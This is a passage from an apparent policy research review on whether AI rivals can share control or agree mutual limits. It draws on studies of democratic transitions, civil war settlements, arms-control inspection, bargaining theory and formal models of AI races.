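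McFaul avoids the worst of the selection problem by including failures and measuring strength about a decade before the outcome. But the measure has faults. In Central Asia, the old regimes ran the elections that supposedly showed their popularity. McFaul also changed a few codings by hand, such as counting Albania as balanced because its first parliament soon fell apart. Poland is coded as having dominant democrats, although the two sides struck their Round Table bargain before the vote that revealed that dominance.

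The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt objected that the balance of power is part of the outcome, and that deeper causes such as geography and history explain both. McFaul concedes that these causes shaped the balance but replies that they had produced no democracy in Poland a century earlier, so the circumstances of 1989 must have mattered too. Location also mattered. Romania and Bulgaria became more democratic while trying to join the European Union and NATO, whereas border wars held back Armenia, Georgia and Bosnia. This evidence concerns democracy, which overlaps with shared control but is not the same thing.

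### Settlements of civil wars

Settling a civil war usually involves sharing control, because the enemies have to live under one government. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter 1997) examined 41 civil wars between 1940 and 1990 and found that only 20 percent ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 55 percent of wars between states. The enemies held formal negotiations in 17 of the 41 civil wars, and in all but one of these they drafted at least a ceasefire. But only eight of the 17 negotiations led to a settlement that both sides signed and carried out, according to Walter's later article *Designing Transitions from Civil War*.

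Walter blames a commitment problem. Two states that make peace can each keep an army, so a state that has misjudged its enemy is often no worse off than before. To end a civil war by agreement, both sides must eventually disband their forces and join a single army, and whoever does so in good faith may be helpless if the other side cheats. Disarming in stages only delays that risk. Military stalemates were common in these wars but often did not even lead to talks.

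Negotiations always succeeded when an outside power promised to enforce the terms, and usually failed otherwise. Walter thinks such a promise is credible only if the guarantor has its own reasons to keep it, has enough force to punish whichever side cheats, and shows its resolve, for instance by stationing troops. Britain met these conditions in Zimbabwe, and Syria did in Lebanon. Walter adds in *Committing to Peace* that the parties need guaranteed places in the first post-war government.

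Walter's study includes wars without any negotiations, so it is less prone to selection bias than a list of peace treaties would be. Still, "always" refers to only a few successes, and outside powers may prefer to send troops where peace is already likely. Walter also accepts that no guarantee will end a war that the combatants want to continue.

If AI rivals agreed to mutual limits, each would keep its own models and staff, so the agreement would be more like peace between states. Merging their projects would be more like ending a civil war. The US government could perhaps guarantee a merger between two American companies, but no outside power could punish either the United States or China for breaking a pact.

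Guarantees can also come from the terms of the deal. In *Institutionalizing Peace*, Hartzell and Hoddie (2003) distinguished four kinds of power-sharing: political (such as seats in the cabinet), territorial (regional autonomy), military (a joint army) and economic (a division of state revenues). They used survival analysis, a statistical method for studying how long something lasts, to examine 38 civil wars that ended through negotiations between 1945 and 1998. They found that the more kinds of power-sharing a settlement specified, the more likely peace was to endure.

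That is encouraging for designers of pacts, but the sample included only wars in which the parties had already reached a settlement, so it cannot show whether power-sharing helps enemies reach one. The enemies who agreed to four kinds of sharing may also have been readier for peace than those who agreed to one. A companion paper, *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements* (Hoddie and Hartzell, 2003), found in a sample of 16 agreements that peace was more likely to last when the parties fully carried out the military terms. But former enemies who trust each other will find it easier both to merge their armies and to stay at peace.

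Later research casts doubt on whether power-sharing has much effect. Pospieszna and Schneider (2013) found in *The Illusion of "Peace through Power-sharing"* that how a war ended influenced whether a country adopted power-sharing, and that power-sharing did not prevent new conflict. This is roughly what one would expect if selection explained the earlier results. Some of the disagreement may come from differing definitions. James Fearon and David Laitin counted only nine cases of power-sharing after civil wars since 1945, far fewer than scholars who define the term more broadly.

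Fontana, Kartsonaki and colleagues (2020), in *The dataset of Political Agreements in Internal Conflicts (PAIC)*, tried to improve the data by coding 286 agreements from 60 countries, signed between 1989 and 2016. When they replicated Hartzell and Hoddie's later book, they found that commissions, which earlier datasets had overlooked, mattered in the long run. Their coding is much more detailed, but they too studied only signed agreements. *Peace for Our Time* also criticizes power-sharing for reducing violence only among the signatories, while armed groups outside the deal go on fighting. A pact among the leading AI developers would likewise do little to restrain a developer that had not joined.

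### Parity and war between states

Research on war between states avoids one part of the selection problem by looking at all pairs of states, including those that never quarrelled. Stuart Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992) covered 1816 to 1965 and counted each pair in each year as one observation. War broke out in fewer than a hundred of about 200,000 observations. Bremer measured strength by population, industry and military resources, so the outcome of a war did not affect the measure. War was less likely when one state was more than ten times as strong as the other, but this mattered less than whether the two were neighbours, allies, rich or democratic.

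A separate school, power transition theory, holds that war between great powers is most likely when a rising state catches up with the dominant one. In *The War Ledger* (1980), A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler compared the strongest powers since 1860, measuring strength by national income. They found no wars between powers that were clearly unequal, and none between equals when neither was overtaking the other. When one was overtaking the other, war followed in five of ten cases, which is a striking pattern but a very small sample.

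An earlier study by J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey (1972) found a less consistent pattern. They examined how concentrated power was among all the major states, rather than within pairs. More concentration went with more war in the nineteenth century but with less war in the twentieth.

The evidence leans towards war being less likely when one state is much stronger than when rivals are equal, and most likely when one state is overtaking another. But it is weak evidence about sharing, because a much weaker state may avoid war by giving in, and these statistics would count that as peace even if the stronger state took everything it wanted. Much of the data also predates nuclear deterrence. If the finding about overtaking applies to AI, a field in which the leader keeps changing would be more dangerous than one in which rivals stay equal.

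### Why inspection can prevent a deal

States that avoid war still spend heavily on preparing for it, even when an agreed limit on arms would leave both sides better off. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out that this is incomplete, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. They argue that inspectors may see too much, since a visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles can also reveal how to attack it.

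In their model, one state could arm in secret and the other monitors it. Leaving out the small discount for delay, the first state will keep the deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the most that the other state can offer in return for compliance, G is how much better off the cheating state would be with the new weapons than if it were punished, and k is the cost of building them. The left side is the expected loss from being found out, which happens either when monitoring catches the attempt or when the attempt succeeds and so reveals itself. The right side is the temptation to cheat.

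Suppose that λ is 10 percent, S is 3, G is 20 and k is 0.5. The temptation is then 1.5, and to outweigh it, monitoring must catch at least 44 percent of attempts. If the weapons were more valuable, with G at 30, monitoring would have to catch about 81 percent.

The state under inspection can also accept only limited monitoring, because opening up reveals more about its defences. Past some point, the other state would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. If that point comes when monitoring catches 60 percent of attempts, a deal is possible in the first example but not in the second. If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. An extension of the model by Coe and Vaynman gives similar results when both states can arm.

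They test the argument on Iraq after 1990, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, most often at sites connected with Saddam Hussein's personal security. It had reason to fear inspections because the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. Between the wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were. Limits on battleships avoided this problem because they needed no inspectors.

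The best evidence comes from negotiations between the same rivals at different times. In the early 1980s the United States asked for inspections "anytime anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, and later realised it could not accept such inspections itself. In the second round of talks, the two sides settled on much narrower access, including a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of the permitted ones. They signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987. But Gorbachev had come to power between the two rounds, so a change in Soviet aims may explain some of the success.

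Coe and Vaynman reduce the selection problem by including failed negotiations and by using documents to establish what officials believed at the time. But they chose the three settings for variety rather than at random. The arms races in those settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so they are important, but we can't use that figure to estimate what share of failed agreements the trade-off caused.

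Others put more weight on what the rivals want. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that China and Russia want to overturn the order that the United States wants to preserve, so no method of inspection could produce a meaningful agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more mildly that verification matters only once both sides are open to a deal. Even a signed agreement is weak evidence of goodwill, because, as Maurer (2018) shows in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, successful agreements have served several purposes at once, including gaining an advantage over the other side. A deal can also collapse after the inspection problem has been solved, as the INF Treaty did.

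The trade-off looks severe for AI. Coe and Vaynman expect that inspections will need to be more intrusive when a military capability closely resembles a civilian one, and a data centre that trains a military model may look just like one that serves paying customers. A further difficulty, according to Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), is that states do not want to limit valuable civilian uses. An inspector who can tell what a data centre is training might also learn the methods behind it. Joint ownership would not remove this risk, since partners with a real say over a system would need to know a good deal about how it works.

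Coe and Vaynman suggest that better sensors could help, as satellites did in the Cold War, and that open societies should find it easier to monitor each other. A third party could also inspect both sides and report only whether they were complying. Both sides would have to trust the third party to keep their secrets, and the CIA's use of the inspectors in Iraq gives them a reason to doubt that it would.

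## Bargaining theory on when a rival accepts a share

In theory, a balance of power could also lead rivals to share control because they are uncertain who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the United States and China agreeing in advance that whichever country wins a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both might want this deal, they argue, because a guaranteed 20 percent of future power and resources is worth more than a 20 percent chance of all of it. Once one country has won, it no longer has a reason to share.

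In their example, the rivals would not share control, because the loser would get safety and wealth but no vote on what the winner's systems do. The reasoning would also apply to votes in a joint project, because it depends on how much each rival gets, not on what form the share takes.

### Why a certain share can beat a gamble

Suppose, for illustration, that a share *s* of future power is worth the square root of *s* to its holder. The first portions matter most, because they might secure a country's survival, so half of all power is worth about 0.71 as much as all of it. A rival that wins everything with probability *p*, and otherwise gets nothing, expects a value of *p* from the contest. It will accept any share above *p*², because the square root of that share is larger than *p*. With a 20 percent chance of winning, it would accept any share above 4 percent.

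The other rival wins with probability 1 − *p* and will accept any share above (1 − *p*)². Subtracting both minimum demands from the whole leaves the room for a deal:

1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

| Odds | Least the favourite accepts | Least the underdog accepts | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 25% | 25% | 0.50 |
| 80/20 | 64% | 4% | 0.32 |
| 99/1 | 98.01% | 0.01% | about 0.02 |

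In this example, balance widens the range of deals both rivals would accept but is not necessary, because both gain from a deal even at odds of 99 to 1. At those odds, however, the weaker rival would get less than 2 percent, which few people would call shared control.

With more rivals, the room for a deal is larger still. If five are evenly matched, each has a 20 percent chance of winning and would settle for 4 percent, so their minimum demands add up to only a fifth of the whole. But this simple calculation leaves out the possibility that three of the five could strike a deal at the expense of the other two.

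The room for a deal depends on the assumption that both rivals value power by its square root. If both instead value power in proportion to its size and the contest wastes nothing, an underdog with a 20 percent chance of winning demands at least 20 percent of the power and the favourite demands at least 80, so no split is better for both than fighting. The same is true at any other odds. If only one rival values power in proportion, the room is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is either rival's chance of winning, which is half the room under the original assumption.

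A balance of power can even make a deal harder to reach. Suppose both rivals care mostly about coming out on top, so that a share *s* is worth only *s*² and half of all power is worth only a quarter as much as all of it. Two evenly matched rivals would each hold out for more than 70 percent. Their combined demands would exceed the total by 41 percentage points at even odds, but by fewer than 10 at odds of 99 to 1. So the argument for balance holds only if leaders dislike gambling with power.

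Rivals also have a reason to settle that does not depend on their attitudes to risk. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes two rivals who must split $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each of them $20, and each has an even chance of winning. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Political scientists call these splits the bargaining range. It exists because fighting wastes something the rivals could have divided.

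Fearon assumes that each side loses a fixed amount by fighting, whereas Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, assumes that fighting destroys a fraction of the prize. If it destroys a tenth, and both sides value the prize in proportion to its size, the bargaining range is exactly a tenth of the prize wide, whatever each side's odds of winning. For such rivals, the room for a deal comes from the destructiveness of fighting, and a balance of power does not widen it.

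The potential wealth from AI might strengthen this reason to settle. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if cooperation helps the world reach abundance safely, a rival could get more from a smaller share of a much larger total than it could expect from trying to win. This argument applies only if the rivals believe that racing puts that abundance at risk.

A wide bargaining range does not guarantee agreement. Each side wants the terms that favor it most, and neither knows exactly how little the other would accept. Fearon shows that a state in this position will often accept some risk of war by demanding more, in the hope of getting better terms.

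### Promises that a stronger rival would break

So far this section has assumed that the rivals make one deal and keep it. But no court can make states keep a deal, and the balance of power may shift after they sign. Fearon and Powell treat this commitment problem as a major cause of war between rational states, even when the two sides know everything about each other.

In a second illustration, two rivals divide a pie worth 1 in every period. Each values next period's pie at 0.9 of this period's, so all the pies together are worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 today. Either rival can start a fight. The winner takes every pie from then on, and each side loses 1 by fighting.

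Suppose winning is worth 10 and fighting destroys 1. One side has an even chance of winning now but expects its chance to fall to 0.1 in the next period and stay there. If it fights now, it expects 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If it waits, fighting later will be worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0, so its rival will be able to offer it nothing without provoking a fight. The most it can gain by waiting is the whole of today's pie, worth 1, so it fights now.

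Both sides would do better with a permanent even split, worth 5 to each, than by fighting now, which each expects to be worth 4. But in the next period the rising side could fight and expect 8, or dictate its terms and take all 10, so it cannot credibly promise today that it will settle for 5.

If the odds fall only to 0.45, fighting in the next period will still be worth 3.5 to the declining side, and its rival will have to offer at least that much. Waiting can then be worth 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15, slightly more than fighting now, and a deal is possible.

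The assumption that the stronger side will dictate terms is harsh. Powell uses a more generous one, in which the rising side can promise everything except what it could secure by fighting. In the example, it could secure 8 of the 10, which leaves 2 for the declining side and makes waiting worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, still less than 4. A deal fails if the odds drop below about 43 percent on the harsh assumption, or about 23 percent on the generous one.

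Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts more in a single period than the rivals save by not fighting, so a steady balance matters more than an even one. Two rivals whose odds of winning a fight stay at 80 to 20 can accept a deal that reflects those odds, while two equals who expect the odds to be 90 to 10 next year may not find a deal they both accept. Organski and Kugler's finding about great powers overtaking each other fits this rule. Any pact therefore depends heavily on how fast AI could shift the odds.

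A commitment problem doesn't always end in a fight. If fighting took 4 or more off each side's payoff in the example, the declining side would gain nothing by fighting, even if its odds of winning were about to collapse. It would take today's pie and then submit. Nuclear weapons might keep the peace between the United States and China in this way, though without a pact. A company that is falling behind cannot start a war. The nearest equivalent is probably a sprint, spending what it has or releasing systems early while it still has a chance.

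Secret cheating creates a similar difficulty. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. In the $100 example, if whoever attacks by surprise wins 75 percent of the time, a surprise attack is worth $75 minus the $20 cost of fighting, or $55. Each side must then receive at least $55 to refrain, but there is only $100 to divide. A pact to pause AI development would have this weakness if a few months of secret work could give a party a commanding lead. Fearon doubts that surprise often has such an extreme effect in war, and thinks it more often makes other problems worse by shrinking the range of stable deals.

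A balance may also be expensive to maintain. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower wrote to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but that the cost of doing so indefinitely might force the United States to consider starting a war at a time it chose. Powell uses the letter to show that the cost of deterrence can make peace worth less than it seems. In the example with the pie, suppose that each side must spend 0.3 per period to keep up with the other. An even split is then worth only 2 to each, while a fight that would end the spending is worth 4. Peace would become the better choice again if mutual limits cut each side's spending below 0.1.

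Rivals have some ways to ease a commitment problem without a court to enforce their agreements. A rising state can give away or limit some of its new strength so that others have no reason to attack it. Fearon sees this in the old European custom of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. A leading AI developer could do something similar by giving a rival access to its models or chips, which would keep the balance of power steady.

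Making the prize smaller can also help. In *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, Liu and Wen (2021) model a rising state that keeps its trade barriers, at a cost to itself, because a declining rival has less reason to start a trade war over a smaller market. They think this fits relations between the United States and China, where trade barriers fell after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and a trade war followed in 2018. The trade war had many other causes, so this one case is weak evidence. They also cite a model by Schram in which the declining side uses low-level conflict to slow the shift in power. Pacing could slow the shift by agreement instead, if both sides could check that it was happening.

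### Dividing power, valuing it and guessing the odds

Both illustrations assume the rivals can divide power in any proportion. Fearon thinks they usually can, at least in principle. Most disputes involve several issues, so a side that loses on one can gain on another or take money instead, as France did when it sold Louisiana to the United States. Rivals can also take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses in Sicily apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

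In practice, politics often prevents rivals from dividing what they are fighting over. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and probably nobody suggested that the candidates alternate. Alternating would have broken too many conventions to be acceptable at home. Yet Colombia's parties did alternate in the presidency for 16 years, so rivals can come to see something as divisible when the alternative is bad enough.

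Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility alone never explains a war. If one side had a 60 percent chance of winning an indivisible prize by fighting, both sides would do better to hold a lottery with the same odds and avoid the losses of war. He compares this to binding arbitration, which is cheaper than going to court but useless if the loser can ignore the result. So the obstacle is again commitment. Two governments could in theory draw lots for control of the first superintelligence, but it is hard to imagine the loser handing over its data centres.

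Some shares are also sources of power, so giving one up weakens a party's position in the next round of bargaining. In 1939 Stalin demanded a few tiny islands from Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

This danger depends on the size of each concession. In a model by Fearon that Powell describes, one side can keep conceding territory without a war as long as each concession changes its chance of winning a war only slightly. A single concession, such as a mountain pass, can lead to war if it changes that chance sharply. Powell calculates that if fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, the change must be at least *d* ÷ (1 − *d*) to make war certain. If fighting destroys 20 percent, that is 25 percentage points, which he considers implausibly large for most territory.

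AI may be harder to divide than other things rivals bargain over. A rival that obtains a full copy of the leader's best model gets almost everything at once, and the leader can't take it back. But rivals can divide time on a cluster of chips by the hour and profits in any proportion, so a pact would probably be easier to build around computing power and money than around the models themselves.

The assumption that leaders dislike gambling with power is harder to test. Most people dislike gambling with their wealth, and economists measure this with an index of relative risk aversion. The square root in the first illustration scores 0.5 on this index. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that people usually score above 1 and that US guidelines for cost-benefit analysis assume 1.4, so the illustration seems cautious. But applied literally to power, any index of 1 or more implies that a leader would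 accept the tiniest share to avoid the slightest risk of getting nothing, and many leaders in history have not behaved like that.

Fearon expects most leaders to be cautious when defeat could cost them territory and office, with Adolf Hitler as a possible exception. A single exception can matter a great deal. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned that no concession it could tolerate would satisfy Hitler.

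Leaders may also gamble because their own share differs from their country's. Powell shows this with a model of a government that is more likely to stay in office if it fights and wins than if it compromises. Suppose a country has an even chance of winning a contest that destroys a tenth of the prize. The country should accept any share above 45 percent, and its rival would concede up to 55 percent. But its leader gets 80 percent of the country's share while in office and 20 percent out of office. The leader has a 50 percent chance of keeping office after a compromise and a 90 percent chance after a victory. This leader will hold out for about 67 percent, which is more than the rival would concede. The head of an AI company who expects the board or investors to punish a compromise has a similar reason to refuse one that would be good for the company.

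The calculations also assume that the rivals agree on the odds. If fighting costs each side $20 and both are certain of winning Fearon's $100, each expects $80 from a fight, and no split can satisfy them both. Some optimism still leaves room for a deal, until the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to 140 percent (70 percent each, for example). An even balance makes it easy for both sides to be too optimistic, as McFaul's study of transitions from communism suggested.

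Rivals could correct their estimates of who would win by sharing what they know, but they have reasons to bluff and keep secrets. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost sure they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at 50 percent if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies but could not use it to win concessions, because the Russians would not have believed its claims without proof, and proof would have revealed its plan of attack. A government with AI systems that can break into a rival's networks faces the same problem, because a convincing demonstration would show the rival which weaknesses to repair.

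MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI might help rivals reach a deal. Each side could entrust its secrets to an AI delegate, and the delegates would negotiate, report the deal and forget everything else. Both sides would have to trust the delegates and the computers they ran on, which may be as hard as trusting an inspector.

Secrecy and bluffing are too common to explain much by themselves. Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular crisis ends in war is partly a matter of chance. Likewise, we can use the theory to identify conditions that make a pact between AI rivals easier or harder to reach, but not to predict whether particular rivals will sign one.

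Better information about each rival's capabilities would reduce double optimism, but it might also reveal that one of them is almost certain to win, which would weaken the argument from uncertainty. In the first illustration, moving from even odds to 99 to 1 removes 96 percent of the room for a deal. The best time for a pact is when the rivals share roughly the same doubts about who will win, which may not last.

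### Making a future winner's promises credible

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) address the commitment problem by asking how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it gained a decisive advantage. They worry that another government might believe such an advantage is possible and attack before the United States gains it, though they do not themselves assume that it is possible.

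The restraint they describe is a much smaller concession than sharing control. The United States would keep its AI systems and its lead, and other countries would keep their sovereignty. This resembles the tiny share that a 99-to-1 underdog would accept in the first illustration, but it could still be worth a lot to a government that values survival above everything else.

The most familiar way to make a promise believable is to penalize breaking it. A US president could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, and would risk a loss of reputation by breaking that promise. But American voters might not punish a broken promise to an adversary if the United States gained from it, and a country that dominated all others would have little to fear from other countries' disapproval. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that powerful AI has made far richer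 and stronger, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem.

Spending money up front to show good faith works even less well. A restrained government would pay to avoid a preventive attack, but an aggressive one would pay at least as much, because avoiding an attack would also give it time to become dominant. Rivals therefore could not tell the two apart. Intentions can also change, since officials leave office and may want different things once they have the power to get them.

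For the near term, Patell and Guest propose combining several modest measures:

- Developers could write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave.
- The president could appoint military and political leaders with a record of restraint.
- Congress could require the president to consult it before using force against another state, and could narrow the exceptions that let presidents delay or limit reports on covert action.

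They think that each of these would probably be inadequate alone, but that several together might reassure an adversary.

Stronger guarantees would make an attack impossible, or nearly so. AI systems might lack the capabilities needed to dominate other countries, or might refuse to help even if their government ordered them to. Patell and Guest see serious technical obstacles. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably. Rivals would need to verify that the systems they knew about were safe and that no secret ones existed. A system good at ordinary research could also help invent new weapons or build a successor without the same limits.

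Their more speculative proposals are meant to change what a future winner would gain by breaking its word. One is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the United States forfeits if it breaks its promise. The United States could, for instance, keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival.

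In the pie example, the rising side gains up to 5 by breaking an even split, so the deposit it stands to lose must be worth more than 5. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for a real decisive advantage. A deposit large enough to matter might be politically impossible, and a dominant United States might take it back by force.

Weapons could also have built-in limits that prevent them from striking first, and an American first strike could automatically lock or destroy important American assets, such as the power supply to military data centres. Either mechanism would have to correctly identify the attacker, even though both sides would have reasons to deceive it. The United States could also build other weapons without the limits. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such constraints today, and they are not sure it should.

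They find that the United States would have the most difficulty making a credible promise of restraint when everyone is certain that it will gain a decisive advantage. This is easier if adversaries doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will gain it, or that the United States would use it against them. Partial reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack. The promise also may not need to be permanent if the adversaries expect to catch up.

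## Formal models of AI races

Bargaining theory mostly takes each rival's odds of winning as given. In a race, rivals can improve their own odds by hurrying, but this raises the risk of disaster for everyone. There are several mathematical models of this choice, and in most of them, rivals develop AI faster and less safely when there are more of them. Results for evenly matched rivals vary more. They may race or hold back, depending mainly on how bad they think a disaster would be and whether any of them can pull ahead.

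All of these models are about speed and safety. None includes an option for the rivals to set up a joint project and vote on what it does, so the models are more useful for understanding mutual limits than shared control.

### Why a small lead is dangerous

Most later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). In this model, each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That team's safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended, and if it doesn't, there is a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At the maximum enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

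Suppose everyone knows how capable everyone else is. The best team is ahead of the second by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The second team could catch up by cutting its own safety to *s* − Δ, which would also be its chance of success. If it holds back, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team. It will hold back as long as

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, or *s* ≤ Δ ÷ *e*

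The leader will therefore take precautions only up to a safety level of Δ ÷ *e*, its lead divided by the level of enmity, capped at full safety. With maximum enmity, a lead of 0.3 gives 30 percent safety. Two exactly level teams take no precautions, so parity is the most dangerous situation in this model.

Extra teams make close races more common. With *n* teams, the average lead is μ ÷ (*n* + 1), so going from two teams to five halves it. The probability of disaster also depends on what the teams know. The table shows this probability, calculated from the model's formulas, when μ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum.

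| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows a rival is close behind will take more risks than a team that knows nothing and has to choose its safety level for an average race. But adding teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Teams with only that knowledge take risks only if they are weak, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. When μ, the importance of skill relative to risk-taking, is 10, the danger falls from about 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five.

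If a close race is the problem, a government could try to widen the gap between developers. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, found that a large enough subsidy to one developer can produce any desired level of safety, because that developer then has the resources both to win and to be careful. A government could do this for a domestic company. Between the United States and China, no one could provide such a subsidy, and the country left behind might see falling behind as a reason to strike first.

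### Two states that can race or pause

In Armstrong and his co-authors' model, a disaster is never worse than a rival's victory at maximum enmity. A government might well think that human extinction would be worse than coming second. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for this. They model two states that each decide once whether to race to superintelligence or to pause, and the result depends on four quantities:

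- The capability gap (Δ) between the front-runner and the laggard is 0 at parity and has no upper limit.
- The winner's advantage (*W*) is how much a state loses if its rival wins safely. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, so at a *W* of 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of losing control (*C*) is the harm that an uncontrolled superintelligence does to both states, measured against the value of a safe victory. It can be much larger than 1.
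- Technological uncertainty (σ) is how loosely a lead in capability translates into victory.

In the model, a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system, a figure taken from surveys of AI researchers. A state that wins while pausing has no such risk. However, racing against a state that pauses raises the odds of winning from 50 to 82 percent when the two states are at parity and σ is 0.1.

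The next table applies the formulas to two equal states when the winner takes all. Each number is what one state can expect.

| Cost of losing control | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Pause while the rival races | Both race | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 | Both pause or both race |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

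An outcome is stable, or an equilibrium, if neither state would gain by changing its choice alone. When the cost is 1, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both paused. Roussel and his co-authors call this world Preemption. When the cost is 4, each state wants to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races, so the result depends on whether they trust each other. They call this world Trust. When the cost is 10, each state does better by pausing whatever the other does, and they call this world Safe Harmony.

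Their fourth world, Subversion, arises when the states are unequal. A front-runner with a 95 percent chance of winning pauses, because racing could add at most 5 points to that chance and would put the whole victory at a 15 percent risk of disaster. The laggard has little chance of winning safely, so it races unless it thinks a disaster would be very bad. With the disaster cost set at 1, a front-runner whose chance of winning on equal terms is above about 90 percent pauses whatever the laggard does. Below that, it may have to race because the laggard is racing. This is why pre-emptive racing dominates near parity when both states think losing control would do them little harm.

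Equality between rivals can make a mutual pause possible, but it can also make one less certain. Equal states can keep up a pause once losing control would be about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, while a state that is very far behind will join one only from about 4.2 times, so balance makes a pause possible at a ratio of three. But equal states may still race out of mistrust until the ratio reaches about 8.9. At a ratio of six, for example, an equal pair might race even though a very unequal pair is certain to pause.

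These thresholds depend heavily on the other assumptions. If σ doubles to 0.2, the two thresholds for equal states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2. If *W* falls to 0.7 instead, they become 0.8 and 5.9. The winner might not take all. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could completely dominate the others. AGI means AI at least as able as the best people at every mental task.

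The pause in this model is also more attractive than a real moratorium would be. When both states pause, one of them still gets superintelligence safely, so each expects 0.50, and neither loses anything by the delay. Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders increasingly see the danger, citing open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes since 2023. This is evidence of concern, but we can't infer from it whether any government puts the cost at 1 or at 10.

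### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race), rather than choosing once and for all whether to race or pause. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g*, slower than a race. There is no danger while neither firm's capability is above the threshold. Once either firm exceeds it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits.

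Each firm's profits grow with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrink with its rival's, at a smaller rate β. The economists compare two strategies, racing and pacing. A firm that races always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up, and the leader chooses its best response. If safety is not too far behind, the leader usually slows down or pauses. Once the firms are level at the threshold, both move along it at speed *g*.

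The comparison is easiest when the hazard, the yearly rate at which disaster strikes while the firms are above the threshold, is a constant λ. Suppose two equal firms start at the threshold, each earning 1 a year, and discount future profits at a rate *r*. If both pace forever, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) without any danger, and each firm is worth

1 ÷ [*r* − *g*(α − β)]

If both race forever, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the risk of disaster reduces their value in the same way as extra discounting:

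1 ÷ [*r* + λ − (α − β)]

Pacing is at least as good when the first denominator is no larger than the second. After cancelling *r* and rearranging, the condition is

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

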